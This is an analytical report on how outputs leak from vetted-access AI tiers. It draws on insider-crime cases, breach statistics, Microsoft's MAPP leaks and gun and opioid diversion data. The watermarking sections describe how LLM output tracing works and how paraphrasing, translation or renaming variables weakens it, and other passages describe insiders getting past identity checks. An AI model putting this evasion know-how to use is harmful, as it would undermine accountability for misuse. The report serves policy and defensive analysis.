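Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, argues that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, resemble insiders because they can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has. This would help an employer find out which agent made a request, but the employer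 would also need to keep the agent's instructions to tell whether it misunderstood its task or an employee told it to do something improper.

### The Trenchant exploits

The closest criminal case to misuse of a cyber tier also involves exploits meant only for approved customers. Peter Williams led Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and previously unknown software flaws. He stole software that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, and he pleaded guilty to selling exploits to a Russian broker, according to The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*.

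From about 2022 to 2025, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which he sold to a Russian broker. He admitted this in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Under several written contracts, the broker agreed to pay him for the components and for continuing support. The broker advertised that it resold exploits to customers including the Russian government.

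In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the employer's loss at $35 million. The US attorney said Williams had sold the tools for up to $4 million, while Lawfare reports that he made $1.3 million. The figures may differ because the broker did not pay everything it promised. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury also sanctioned the broker.

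Williams had presumably passed much stricter checks than an AI company would run. Lawfare reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, then joined one of the companies that became Trenchant and rose to general manager. A background check can find a criminal record or a false CV, but not a crime that someone will decide to commit years later.

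Neither of the department's announcements explains how investigators caught him. If the company discovered the thefts through its own logs, the case would be some evidence that an employer can catch a disloyal insider, though slowly. If the exploits were first found in someone else's possession, that would suggest the employer's controls had failed for three years. Williams's seniority probably made him harder to catch, since employees would normally expect a general manager to deal with suspicious behaviour, not to be responsible for it.

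Williams had to take something that already existed, and a company can at least record who copies its files. An insider with a cyber exemption for an AI model could instead ask it for a new exploit, leaving the employer with no missing or copied file to investigate. But the AI company would often have a record of the request, a kind of record that Trenchant's suppliers had no reason to keep.

### The BlackCat cases

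Three other security professionals went to prison for working with BlackCat, also called ALPHV, a criminal group that developed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. BlackCat let other criminals use its software for a share of the ransoms, and it had attacked more than 1,000 victims worldwide.

Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. Starting in April 2023, the BlackCat gang paid him for confidential information about the negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, which helped it extract as much as possible from them. This account comes from the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

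Martino also attacked other companies with Kevin Martin, another negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. The three men agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left the men roughly $320,000 each. Patients' data leaked in another attack, on a doctor's office.

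| Person | Position | Period of the offences | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams | General manager, Trenchant | About 2022 to 2025 | 87 months |
| Angelo Martino | Ransom negotiator at an incident-response company | From April 2023; the attacks ended late that year | 70 months |
| Kevin Martin | Ransom negotiator, DigitalMint | April to late 2023 | 48 months |
| Ryan Goldberg | Manager of incident response, Sygnia | April to late 2023 | 48 months |

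Martino's betrayal of his clients is the clearest example of insider misuse, since he could sell their negotiating positions only because his job gave him access to them. It may also have been the most profitable part of the scheme. The authorities seized $10 million of assets from him, far more than his share of the one ransom they describe, though some of the difference could come from other ransoms or a rise in the value of his cryptocurrency.

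The evidence that the other attacks depended on the men's jobs is weaker. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* describes the men as abusing their positions. But the Justice Department emphasises their skills and experience, and its announcements don't describe them using an employer's systems to break into a victim's. So the attacks are better evidence that people with security careers can be dishonest than that employers gave the men the means to commit the crimes.

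Martin's employment history also shows a limit of hiring checks. Martino's company hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, according to the Justice Department. A background check could hardly have found a conspiracy that the police had not yet discovered.

Again, the announcements don't explain how investigators first identified the men. They do mention that Goldberg tried to flee abroad and that the FBI tracked him through ten countries. Neither announcement accuses the men's employers of wrongdoing.

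These are also the kinds of jobs that verified-access tiers serve. OpenAI lists incident response among the uses for Daybreak Blue, and an incident-response company could probably show an AI company real clients and qualified staff. If any of the three men's employers had applied in 2023, it would have described its business truthfully.

### Bribed staff and false employees

Outsiders can approach insiders and pay them to misuse their access. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information about them.

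Coinbase told investors that its monitoring had already detected support workers looking at data without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them. The dismissals did not get the data back, and the company concluded that the incidents were part of a single campaign only after the ransom demand.

Bribing someone at a vetted firm could be cheaper than trying to deceive the AI company. The insider could run a few requests during an ordinary working day and pass on the answers, without handing over a credential that the AI company might notice being used from an unusual location. The bribe's size would depend on what the insider stood to lose, so a low-paid contractor might be an easier target than a senior engineer. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this with a verified-access tier.

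Employees can also be vulnerable to blackmail. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) cites data from NetClean, one of its contributors, on about 270,000 work computers. Roughly one employee in 500 had used these computers to view high-risk compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content. Someone could use this to blackmail them, but the data does not show that anyone did.

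An outsider can also get hired. Verizon describes how North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs with stolen identities and pass the interviews. Accomplices in the employer's country keep the company laptops running at their own premises, and the workers control them from abroad, so the employer sees a computer in the expected place. Some of these workers have been among their employers' best new hires.

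Verizon estimates that the workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, with each worker using three to five at a time. Dividing the total by these numbers gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon says only that the number could be in the low thousands and is very uncertain. Employers don't have to disclose that they have hired one of these workers, so nobody has a reliable count of the employers affected.

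The scheme gets around a tier's identity check even when the AI company correctly verifies the employee who signs the application, because the impostor can be a remote developer whom an administrator adds six months later. A background check under the stolen name may only confirm that the name's real owner has a clean record. The employer needs to establish that the person doing the work is the person in the records, and Verizon recommends checking identity at several points in the hiring process.

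It is less clear how many of these workers would be interested in a restricted AI model. Verizon found that the great majority of the activity was meant to earn wages, and it could not substantiate claims that the workers help North Korean state hackers get into their employers' systems. The workers have usually sought programming jobs, but other researchers have found them moving into AI jobs, which tend to pay well. Some might therefore end up working near a restricted model without having sought one.

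### What the breach figures count

Verizon's report, which collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, is one of the largest sources of data on insider misuse. It defines an "incident" as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a "breach" as an incident in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have received data. It uses "privilege misuse" for cases in which people deliberately misuse their access.

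In Verizon's breach data for November 2024 to October 2025, privilege misuse accounted for 766 of 22,624 breaches, or 3.4%. The share was about 7% in the previous year's report and nearly 8% in the one before. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in which organisations supply the data and how well they can detect malicious insiders, so the fall is poor evidence that employees are misusing their access less.

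Much of this misuse is for convenience rather than malicious, such as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60% of the breaches, money in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. If these percentages apply to all 766 breaches, financially motivated insiders caused about 250, or 1.1% of the total.

The commonly quoted figure for "internal actors" is much higher. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts it at 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. But that figure includes breaches caused by employees' mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and Verizon found more than twice as many breaches from errors as from misuse.

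Verizon could identify the type of employee in only 89 misuse breaches, and ordinary users were responsible for 54% of them. Developers and system administrators were responsible for some of the others, which Verizon finds especially worrying because they tend to have more access. People in those jobs are also among the most likely to get a cyber exemption.

These numbers are shares of all breaches, so they don't measure how likely an employee with an exemption is to misuse it. The insider share can fall just because outsiders attack more often. Calculating the likelihood would require knowing how many people have access and how many have misused it, including those who weren't caught. No AI company seems to have published either number.

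The figures might also leave out the most worrying kind of misuse. If an employee used an exempted model to write an exploit for private use, the employer might not lose any data. Under Verizon's definitions, this would not be a breach of the employer, and might not even count as an incident. Any victim of the exploit would probably appear in the statistics as the target of an external attack.

### Known cases involving AI

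There seems to be no public case of an employee of a vetted customer misusing a restricted AI model. In the closest case, a contractor helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, but the contractor worked for a supplier and the only reported uses were harmless.

Anthropic's September report mentions no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models, but this is only modest reassurance. The report covers about eight months, while the Trenchant thefts continued for about three years. A vetted employer that dismissed someone for misuse would also have little reason to announce it publicly, even if it told the AI company as its contract required.

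A criminal case at OpenAI shows that AI companies have to worry about their own staff too. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, and that OpenAI dismissed him. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that he allegedly used chatbots to help plan the recording. A court has yet to decide whether he is guilty.

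Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) think the case shows that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That seems reasonable, but the alleged offence was eavesdropping, which doesn't show that the accused misused a restricted model. Limiting access to models would not stop someone from hiding a recorder in a room.

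### Logs, contracts and dismissal

Employers have ways to control misuse that an AI company lacks when it deals with an anonymous user. An employee who breaks the rules can lose a salary and a career, and is someone the police can identify more easily, while an anonymous user may lose only an account opened with a throwaway email address. All four men in the Trenchant and BlackCat cases went to prison. A vetted employee is therefore plausibly less likely to misuse a model than a random member of the public, although nobody has measured this.

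A lawsuit filed in November 2026 suggests how much an employer may be able to learn from an employee's use of AI. Dorsia, a members-only hospitality company, alleges that a former senior engineer used a Claude account it paid for to plan his move to a rival. Claude allegedly warned him that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. Although the account was an ordinary one, Dorsia could describe the conversations in detail, presumably because it had obtained a record of them.

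Employers also know things that the AI company doesn't. If a tester asks for an exploit against a particular router, the AI company sees a normal request from a testing firm, but the tester's manager can check whether any client has hired the firm to test that router. Fowler recommends logs that record which model someone used "and why", and attaching a job number to each request would be a simple way to record the reason. An employee could enter a false number, but the log would keep it, and a manager could check it against the firm's contracts.

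Verizon reports that organisations have caught numerous breaches simply by reviewing the recent activity of people with access to the most sensitive data when those people resign or lose their jobs. This check suits insiders who take data to a new employer, but it would have been less useful against Williams or Martino, who made money from their access while still in their jobs.

These controls work only if someone uses them, and the employer has mixed incentives. OpenAI's terms give it a financial reason to prevent misuse, but they also require it to report any misuse it finds, and it may then lose its access. A small firm whose business depends on the exemption could choose not to look hard for misuse. Its owner may also be the person who administers the account, reads the logs and misuses the model, in which case the threat of dismissal is no deterrent.

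## Can an output be recalled once a vetted user has passed it on?

An AI company can't recall an answer it has already delivered. Anyone who has the answer can give away a perfect copy and keep the original. Closing the user's account prevents further answers, because every new request has to go through the company's servers, but existing copies remain as useful as before.

An honest recipient, such as a client who was sent an exploit by mistake, may well delete it when asked, and a court can order a company to delete its copies. But nobody can verify that no copies remain, and people who would misuse an exploit are the least likely to delete it. The harm from a leak therefore depends heavily on how long the information stays useful to an attacker.

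### How long different outputs stay dangerous

| Output | What reduces the danger | How long that may take |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | Owners of the affected software install a patch | Days or weeks on well-run systems, years on neglected ones |
| Explanation of an attack technique | Developers stop making the kind of mistake it relies on | Often many years |
| Model answers used to train another model | Little, once people have copies of the trained model, though newer models may make it less important | Until equally capable models are widely available |
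| Biological protocol | Vaccines, treatments or controls on materials may limit the harm | Possibly indefinitely |

These durations are rough judgements, not measurements. An exploit loses value fastest because it relies on a particular mistake in a particular program. A patch removes the mistake, so the exploit fails on every patched machine, no matter who holds copies. General know-how has no such remedy, because an explanation of how to find a type of flaw, or how to combine several flaws, may apply to programs that nobody has written yet.

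No update can make a dangerous biological protocol stop working. A vaccine could protect people from a pathogen made with it, but would take far longer to develop and distribute than most software patches.

Answers used for training are unusual because the recipient may no longer need them once a model has learned from them, and deleting them would not undo that learning. After the distillation campaigns against Claude, Anthropic warned that the resulting models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that the danger would multiply if their developers released them for anyone to download.

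Even for exploits, a patch is an imperfect remedy. It protects only the machines that have it, and some old devices no longer receive updates. It also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by examining what the update changed. Van Horenbeeck wrote in *Inside the MAPP program* (2012) that widely available tools let researchers and attackers do this very quickly.

Microsoft's *CVE-2012-0002 a closer look at MS12-020's critical issue* (2012) predicted that someone would develop a working exploit for one Windows flaw within about 30 days of the patch. An exploit that leaks before the patch can therefore do much more damage than one that leaks a month after it, when attackers may have written their own.

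### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The closest precedent for a leak from a verified-access tier comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has told vetted security firms about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the patches, so that the firms' antivirus and network-protection products can block attacks from the first day. According to Van Horenbeeck, who managed the programme, members in 2012 received a technical account of each flaw, instructions for recognising an attack, and a proof-of-concept file. The file was not itself malicious, but it triggered the flaw so that members could test their products.

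Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Microsoft gives them the information no earlier than they need it, partly to limit the damage from a leak. The information has to stay secret only until Microsoft releases the patch, which is already written and scheduled. A vetted user who uses an AI model to find a new software flaw may have no such date, because the software's maintainer still has to write the patch.

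MAPP is also stricter than the AI tiers about whom it admits. Microsoft's current rules bar members from making products for attacking networks, such as penetration-testing tools, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access serve penetration testers. Even so, MAPP members have been suspected of leaking more than once, and in 2012 Microsoft confirmed that one had broken its confidentiality agreement.

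**The 2012 leak.** On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) wrote on Microsoft's behalf that the code's details "appear to match" the information the company had given to MAPP members.

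The code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. These would suggest that the code had passed through Microsoft, but they wouldn't identify the leaker if every member had received the same ones. Some people also suspected Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, and the Zero Day Initiative, which had bought the details from him. Both denied being the source, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*.

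On 3 May, seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) reports that Microsoft's investigation established that DPTech broke the non-disclosure agreement. SecurityWeek goes further and states that DPTech leaked the code. But Network Computing noted that Microsoft did not explain how it had identified the company or exactly what the company had done. It is therefore not publicly known whether someone at DPTech posted the code, gave it to someone else or failed to protect it.

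Expelling DPTech ended its access to future warnings but didn't remove the code already in circulation. The damage was probably limited because the patch was already out and the code could only crash a machine. When Microsoft first reported the leak, it knew of no public code that let an attacker take control of a machine.

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier, at least a day before that month's update. It attributes them to two Chinese state groups and a third group that Microsoft believes is based in China.

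Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft was investigating whether MAPP had leaked. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Reuters that a leak by a member was the "likeliest scenario". He said members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

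The dates fit a leak, since a member told on 24 June would have had almost two weeks to pass the information on. But the notices may have gone to different members. The last two went out five days and one day before the July update, which are exactly the notice periods Microsoft's current rules set for two levels of membership. If similar rules applied then, a member who first heard on 7 July is an unlikely source.

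Childs also pointed out that most of the attack traffic came from China. This is weak evidence of a leak, because Chinese groups would have attacked from China even if they had found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else who knew.

According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), Microsoft restricted the programme in July by curtailing early warnings to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China. The restriction isn't evidence that a member leaked. It was a sensible precaution either way, since a company under such a law may have to break its promise to Microsoft. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation.

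The affected members now get less information and get it later. A Microsoft spokesman described the replacement for proof-of-concept code as "a more general written description" sent at the same time as the patches, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Under Microsoft's current rules, they get it slightly earlier, six hours before the update. Most other new members get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones can get five days'.

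The SharePoint case also shows why a quick patch may not fully protect customers. Microsoft had to issue further updates, partly because an earlier fix could be bypassed. Attackers had also stolen secret keys from some servers, so Microsoft told customers to replace their keys as well as install the updates.

### From EternalBlue to WannaCry

A patch may also come in time and still fail to prevent a disaster, as happened with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built for its own use. Microsoft patched the underlying flaw on 14 March 2017, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). About a month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch and roughly four weeks after the leak, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware.

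WannaCry infected computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). Microsoft's patch protected newer versions of Windows and computers set to install updates automatically, but many others were still exposed. The attackers might have written their own exploit from the patch, as Microsoft had expected people to do with a different patch in 2012, but the leak had already given them one.

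Fortune reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys how serious the leak was, but a missile works only once, and its owner would notice it missing. Criminals could use EternalBlue in 150 countries at the same time while the NSA still had its own copy. The NSA presumably also guarded its tools more carefully than most testing firms could.

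### Marking each copy

A company that can't recall an output may still find out who leaked it. In 1994 the cryptographers Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed a method called traitor tracing, with pay television as an example. The broadcaster gives each subscriber's decoder a different set of keys. If someone builds a pirate decoder with a subscriber's keys, the broadcaster can examine it and identify the subscriber.

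Later researchers applied a similar idea to the content itself. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) illustrates it with a distributor who sends a film to several reviewers before its release. The distributor makes a different pattern of small changes to the scenes in each copy. If a copy leaks, the pattern shows which reviewer received it.

Reviewers could try to defeat this by combining scenes from several copies. A fingerprinting code is a set of patterns designed so that any such mixture still identifies at least one of the people involved, provided there are no more of them than the distributor planned for. It can't guarantee to identify all of them, because they could leak one person's copy unchanged.

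Text is harder to mark than film, but a language model offers a way to do it. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually has several plausible candidates. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, use these choices to hide a user's number:

1. The company gives each user a 24-bit number, which allows for about 16.8 million users, and uses a secret table to turn it into a longer code of 127 bits.
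2. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.
3. The software makes the model strongly favour the half that matches the next bit of the user's code.
4. To trace a leaked text, the company works out which half each token came from and looks for the closest code in its table.

Any two codes in the table differ in at least 35 places, so the company can still find the right one if up to 17 of the 127 bits are wrong. Bits can be wrong even in unedited text, because sometimes the model's only sensible choice is a token from the wrong half.

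With 200 unedited tokens, Janas and colleagues recovered the right number almost every time. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports an earlier test, also on unedited text, that identified the source among 100,000 users only half the time. But that test allowed just one false alarm per million unmarked texts, and no text was traced to the wrong user. Janas and colleagues' success rate is for marked texts, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A company would need something closer to the stricter test before it accused a customer of leaking.

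Cohen and colleagues also show that tracing a passage to a user requires more text than detecting that a model wrote it. If several users combine their outputs, the length of text that guarantees a trace grows faster than the square of the number of users.

### Whether the mark survives rewriting

Anyone worried about a watermark can try to remove it by paraphrasing the text or translating it into another language and back. The version Janas and colleagues recommend handles deletions and light paraphrasing better because its method of comparing codes allows for missing bits, but it still has difficulty with insertions and heavier rewriting.

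Other results vary with the type of watermark and the language. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that paraphrasing and translation from English to Chinese and back made its watermark harder to detect, although some of the signal returned in longer texts. According to the literature review in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), Mohamed and Gubri found in 2025 that supposedly multilingual watermarks fail in languages with less training data, but that translating the text into a better-supported language restored much of the signal.

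*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its watermark influences the meaning of each passage as well as its words. The software compares possible continuations and favors those whose meaning, expressed as a list of numbers, lies closer to a secret direction. The researchers paraphrased, rewrote, shortened or expanded marked texts from four models. In 46 of 48 combinations of model, data set and type of edit, the watermark was easier to detect than any of the four others tested.

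That improvement doesn't solve the problem of leaks from a tier, because the watermark identifies the model that wrote the text but not the user who asked for it. Ma and colleagues also designed it for diffusion models, which fill in and revise a whole passage over several steps, while most language models write from left to right. Even at the strictest setting they report, the detector could wrongly flag one unmarked text in 200, which is far too high an error rate for accusing customers.

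Exploit code is likely to be harder to mark than prose. A watermark needs choices, and code often leaves the model few of them, because the next token has to be a particular bracket or variable name. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a formula for a widely used type of watermark in which the detector adds up a score for each token. Unmarked text of *T* tokens scores *T* on average. The average for marked text is at least

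*T* + 0.64 × *H*

where *H* is the entropy of the whole text, a measure of how uncertain the model was as it chose the tokens. If the model was almost certain throughout, *H* is close to zero and the watermark leaves very little to detect.

Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta, also tested their own watermark on unedited answers in five languages. It detected 63.3% of the answers when set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 texts. Someone leaking an exploit could make detection harder by renaming variables or rewriting the program in another programming language. If they explained the flaw in their own words, there might be no watermark left.

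### Why tracing doesn't bring anything back

Tracing can deter a leak because the holder risks losing access, being sued or going to prison. It works best on people who have a reputation to protect and expect the leak to become public. An exploit sold to one careful buyer may never become public, and then the AI company has no leaked copy to examine. Tracing also doesn't deter accidental leaks, such as when a holder leaves a file on an open server.

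A watermark also identifies only an account. If a thief used a stolen API key to obtain the exploit, the mark would point to the key's owner. In a more ordinary case, a testing firm might properly report a flaw, only for someone at the receiving company to leak the report, and the mark might then point to the innocent firm. The firm could reduce this risk by marking each recipient's copy itself.

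A watermark in a model's outputs can let its developer detect when someone has used them to train another model without permission. Sander and colleagues found that their watermark carried over into a model trained on marked answers. Detection might support a lawsuit, but it would not remove the copied abilities from the new model.

Watermarking may also be unnecessary for tracing a word-for-word leak, because an AI company that keeps its users' conversations can search them for the leaked text. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it gives each user's outputs a distinct watermark in its cyber tiers.

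### Reporting a flaw means sharing it

Most of the flaws that vetted users find would stay unrepaired if those users were forbidden to pass anything on, though a ban would be the simplest way to prevent leaks. A hospital's security team, for example, can't fix a mistake in an operating system that someone else maintains. It has to give the maintainer enough detail to reproduce the problem, and the maintainer may need to warn other companies that use the same code in their products.

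MAPP exists because sharing too little also does harm. Before it began, security firms had to work out each flaw from Microsoft's updates, in a race with attackers, and protection arrived hours or days after the update. By 2012, according to Van Horenbeeck, it was usually ready when the update came out. He acknowledged that the risk of a leak could never be eliminated but thought the benefits far outweighed it. As the programme's manager, he could be expected to favour it, but the time saved is a concrete benefit, and Microsoft has continued the programme since the 2012 leak.

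Contracts for AI access tiers set few rules for outputs, but standard security practice already includes some. Microsoft requires MAPP members to follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before publishing it. A vetted user can do the same, and can often send a harmless demonstration of the flaw instead of a finished exploit.

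The 2012 leak suggests that the choice of demonstration code affects how much a leak helps attackers. The leaked code could crash a computer but not take it over, so attackers still had to write code that could. They also had an incentive to write it. Network Computing reports that a $1,500 bounty was circulating for the first person to add an exploit for the flaw to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking systems.

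## How much leaks from identity checks on firearms, medicines and bank accounts?

No one has published leak rates for AI tiers, so the nearest evidence comes from gun dealers, pharmacies and the finance industry, which have checked their customers for decades. Published leak rates for these checks range from under 1% to over 40%, largely because people use "diversion rate" to mean different things.

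### Three measures with one name

Suppose doctors in one city prescribe 100 tablets of a painkiller to each of 10,000 patients. A hundred of those patients each give away 20 tablets. In the same city, 200 people take the drug without a prescription, and 180 of them got it from the patients.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holder rate: the share of lawful holders who pass something on | 100 of 10,000 patients | 1% |
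| Unit rate: the share of the goods that lawful holders pass on | 2,000 of 1,000,000 tablets | 0.2% |
| Supply share: the share of unlawful users whom lawful holders supply | 180 of 200 users | 90% |

The holder rate is low and the supply share is high because the city has fifty patients for every unlawful user, so a few careless patients can supply nearly all the unlawful users. The supply share can also change even if patients behave the same way. If the police arrested the dealers who supplied the other 20 users, and those users gave up the drug, the supply share would rise to 100%.

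An AI company deciding whether to admit more applicants would mainly want the holder rate. But none of the three measures counts the people who end up with the drug, and that number probably matters most for how much harm the drug does.

### Where armed prisoners got their guns

In the United States, a licensed gun dealer must run a background check on a buyer, mainly to look for a criminal record. In a straw purchase, someone who can pass the check buys the gun for someone who can't, or who doesn't want their name on the paperwork. Resellers of AI accounts similarly recruit people to pass identity checks for them.

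The most detailed survey of where criminals get guns is now ten years old. The US Justice Department's statistics bureau arranged interviews with 24,848 prisoners in 2016. Based on those interviews, *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) estimates that 287,400 state and federal prisoners had carried or possessed a gun during the crime that put them in prison. The table shows where these prisoners got their guns, leaving out those who didn't answer the question.

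| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| The street or the underground market | 43.2% |
| Family, friends or other individuals, including gifts | 25.3% |
| Shop, pawn shop, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Theft, other than from the victim | 6.4% |
| Other, such as a gun found at the scene | 17.4% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some prisoners named several sources. Only about 7% had bought the gun from a licensed dealer under their own name.

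Part of the explanation is probably that the background check works and criminals therefore go elsewhere, but the survey covers only the last transfer of each gun. A prisoner who bought a pistol on the street may not know that a straw purchaser got it from a shop a month earlier.

For the same reason, the survey can't show how common straw purchases are. About 1% of armed state prisoners and 2% of armed federal ones said they had bought from a licensed dealer under a name other than their own. Another 10.8% of all armed prisoners had received the gun as a gift or had someone buy it for them, a category that includes both genuine gifts and straw purchases. An unknown share of the street guns may also have first been acquired through straw purchases.

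The background check also approved some people who went on to commit a crime with the gun. Of the armed prisoners, 8.2% got their gun from a licensed dealer and 6.7% said that the dealer had run a check, so roughly four in five of these buyers apparently passed. Some may have had clean records at the time, as Peter Williams presumably did when he joined the exploit business he later stole from. The check failed to predict what these buyers would do, but the guns weren't diverted, since the buyers kept them.

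The prisoner survey has several weaknesses. Three in ten of the prisoners selected didn't take part, and more than a tenth of those who had been armed gave no usable answer about where they got the gun. A prisoner might also say "the street" to protect a friend. The survey also leaves out people who carried a gun but never went to prison.

Even so, the prisoner survey allows a rough guess at the holder rate. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 32% of American adults said they owned a gun, which implies more than 80 million owners. If each of the 287,400 armed prisoners had got a gun from a different lawful owner, those owners would be less than 0.4% of all gun owners. The true figure could be higher, because most gun crime doesn't end in a prison sentence. But the calculation shows that a very small share of owners could, in principle, supply guns to almost every criminal in the country,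 even if all the other owners obeyed the law.

### What investigators see

ATF, the federal bureau that regulates firearms, can trace a gun's history further back than a prisoner can. It reviewed 9,708 trafficking investigations that it had closed between 2017 and 2021. The traffickers included straw purchasers and unlicensed dealers, who buy guns mainly to resell them. According to Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*, straw purchasing and unlicensed dealing account for more than half of all trafficked firearms. Everytown campaigns for stricter gun laws, but its figures come from ATF.

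This is consistent with the prisoner survey, in which few people reported buying from a shop. ATF's investigators look for the point where a gun left lawful trade, while prisoners report the person who handed it to them. If someone buys a gun for a trafficker, who then sells it on the street, ATF would record a straw purchase, but a prisoner who bought it from the trafficker would report getting it on the street.

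Investigations have their own bias because they cover only the traffickers agents find. Straw purchasers sign forms at licensed shops, so they are probably easier to trace than burglars. ATF's way of finding cases also changed. In 2017, 13% of the investigations began with a referral from a Crime Gun Intelligence Center, a unit that looks for links between shootings, compared with 33% in 2021. A change in the mix of trafficking methods over those years could therefore partly reflect how ATF found cases.

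ATF also measures "time-to-crime", the time between a gun's last known retail sale and its recovery in a crime. According to AI Analytics, an unofficial guide to the data, ATF treats less than three years as short and as a possible sign of trafficking. But the time can also be short because a buyer shot someone with their own new gun, or because a thief stole the gun soon after its sale. ATF therefore looks for other signs, such as whether police recovered the gun from someone other than the buyer, or in a state with stricter laws than the one where the shop sold it.

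A rise in gun sales will also shorten the average time-to-crime, because more of the guns in circulation are new. Traced guns aren't a random sample of crime guns either. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* warns that police trace only some of the guns used in crime, and that some of the guns they trace weren't used in crime at all. Time-to-crime can help an investigator choose which sales to examine, but it isn't a diversion rate under any of the three definitions.

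### Who supplies misused painkillers

About 6.9 million people in the United States misused prescription opioids in 2025, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the national drug-use survey. The figure in the 2024 survey was 7.6 million. In that survey, SAMHSA also asked everyone who had misused a prescription pain reliever, opioid or not, where they got the last one. The table compares the 2024 results with those from a decade earlier.

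| Source of the last pain reliever misused | 2013–14 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative, for free | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Friend or relative, for money | 11.0% | 6.9% |
| Friend or relative, without asking | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Prescription from one doctor | 22.1% | 40.5% |
| Drug dealer or other stranger | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Anything else | 7.2% | About 10% |

Friends and relatives seem to have become a much less important source of misused medicine, but much of the change may come from a new definition of misuse. Since 2015 the survey has counted people who take more of their own medicine than their doctor prescribed. These people name a doctor as their source, but the drug never leaves the person entitled to it, so these cases aren't evidence of diversion.

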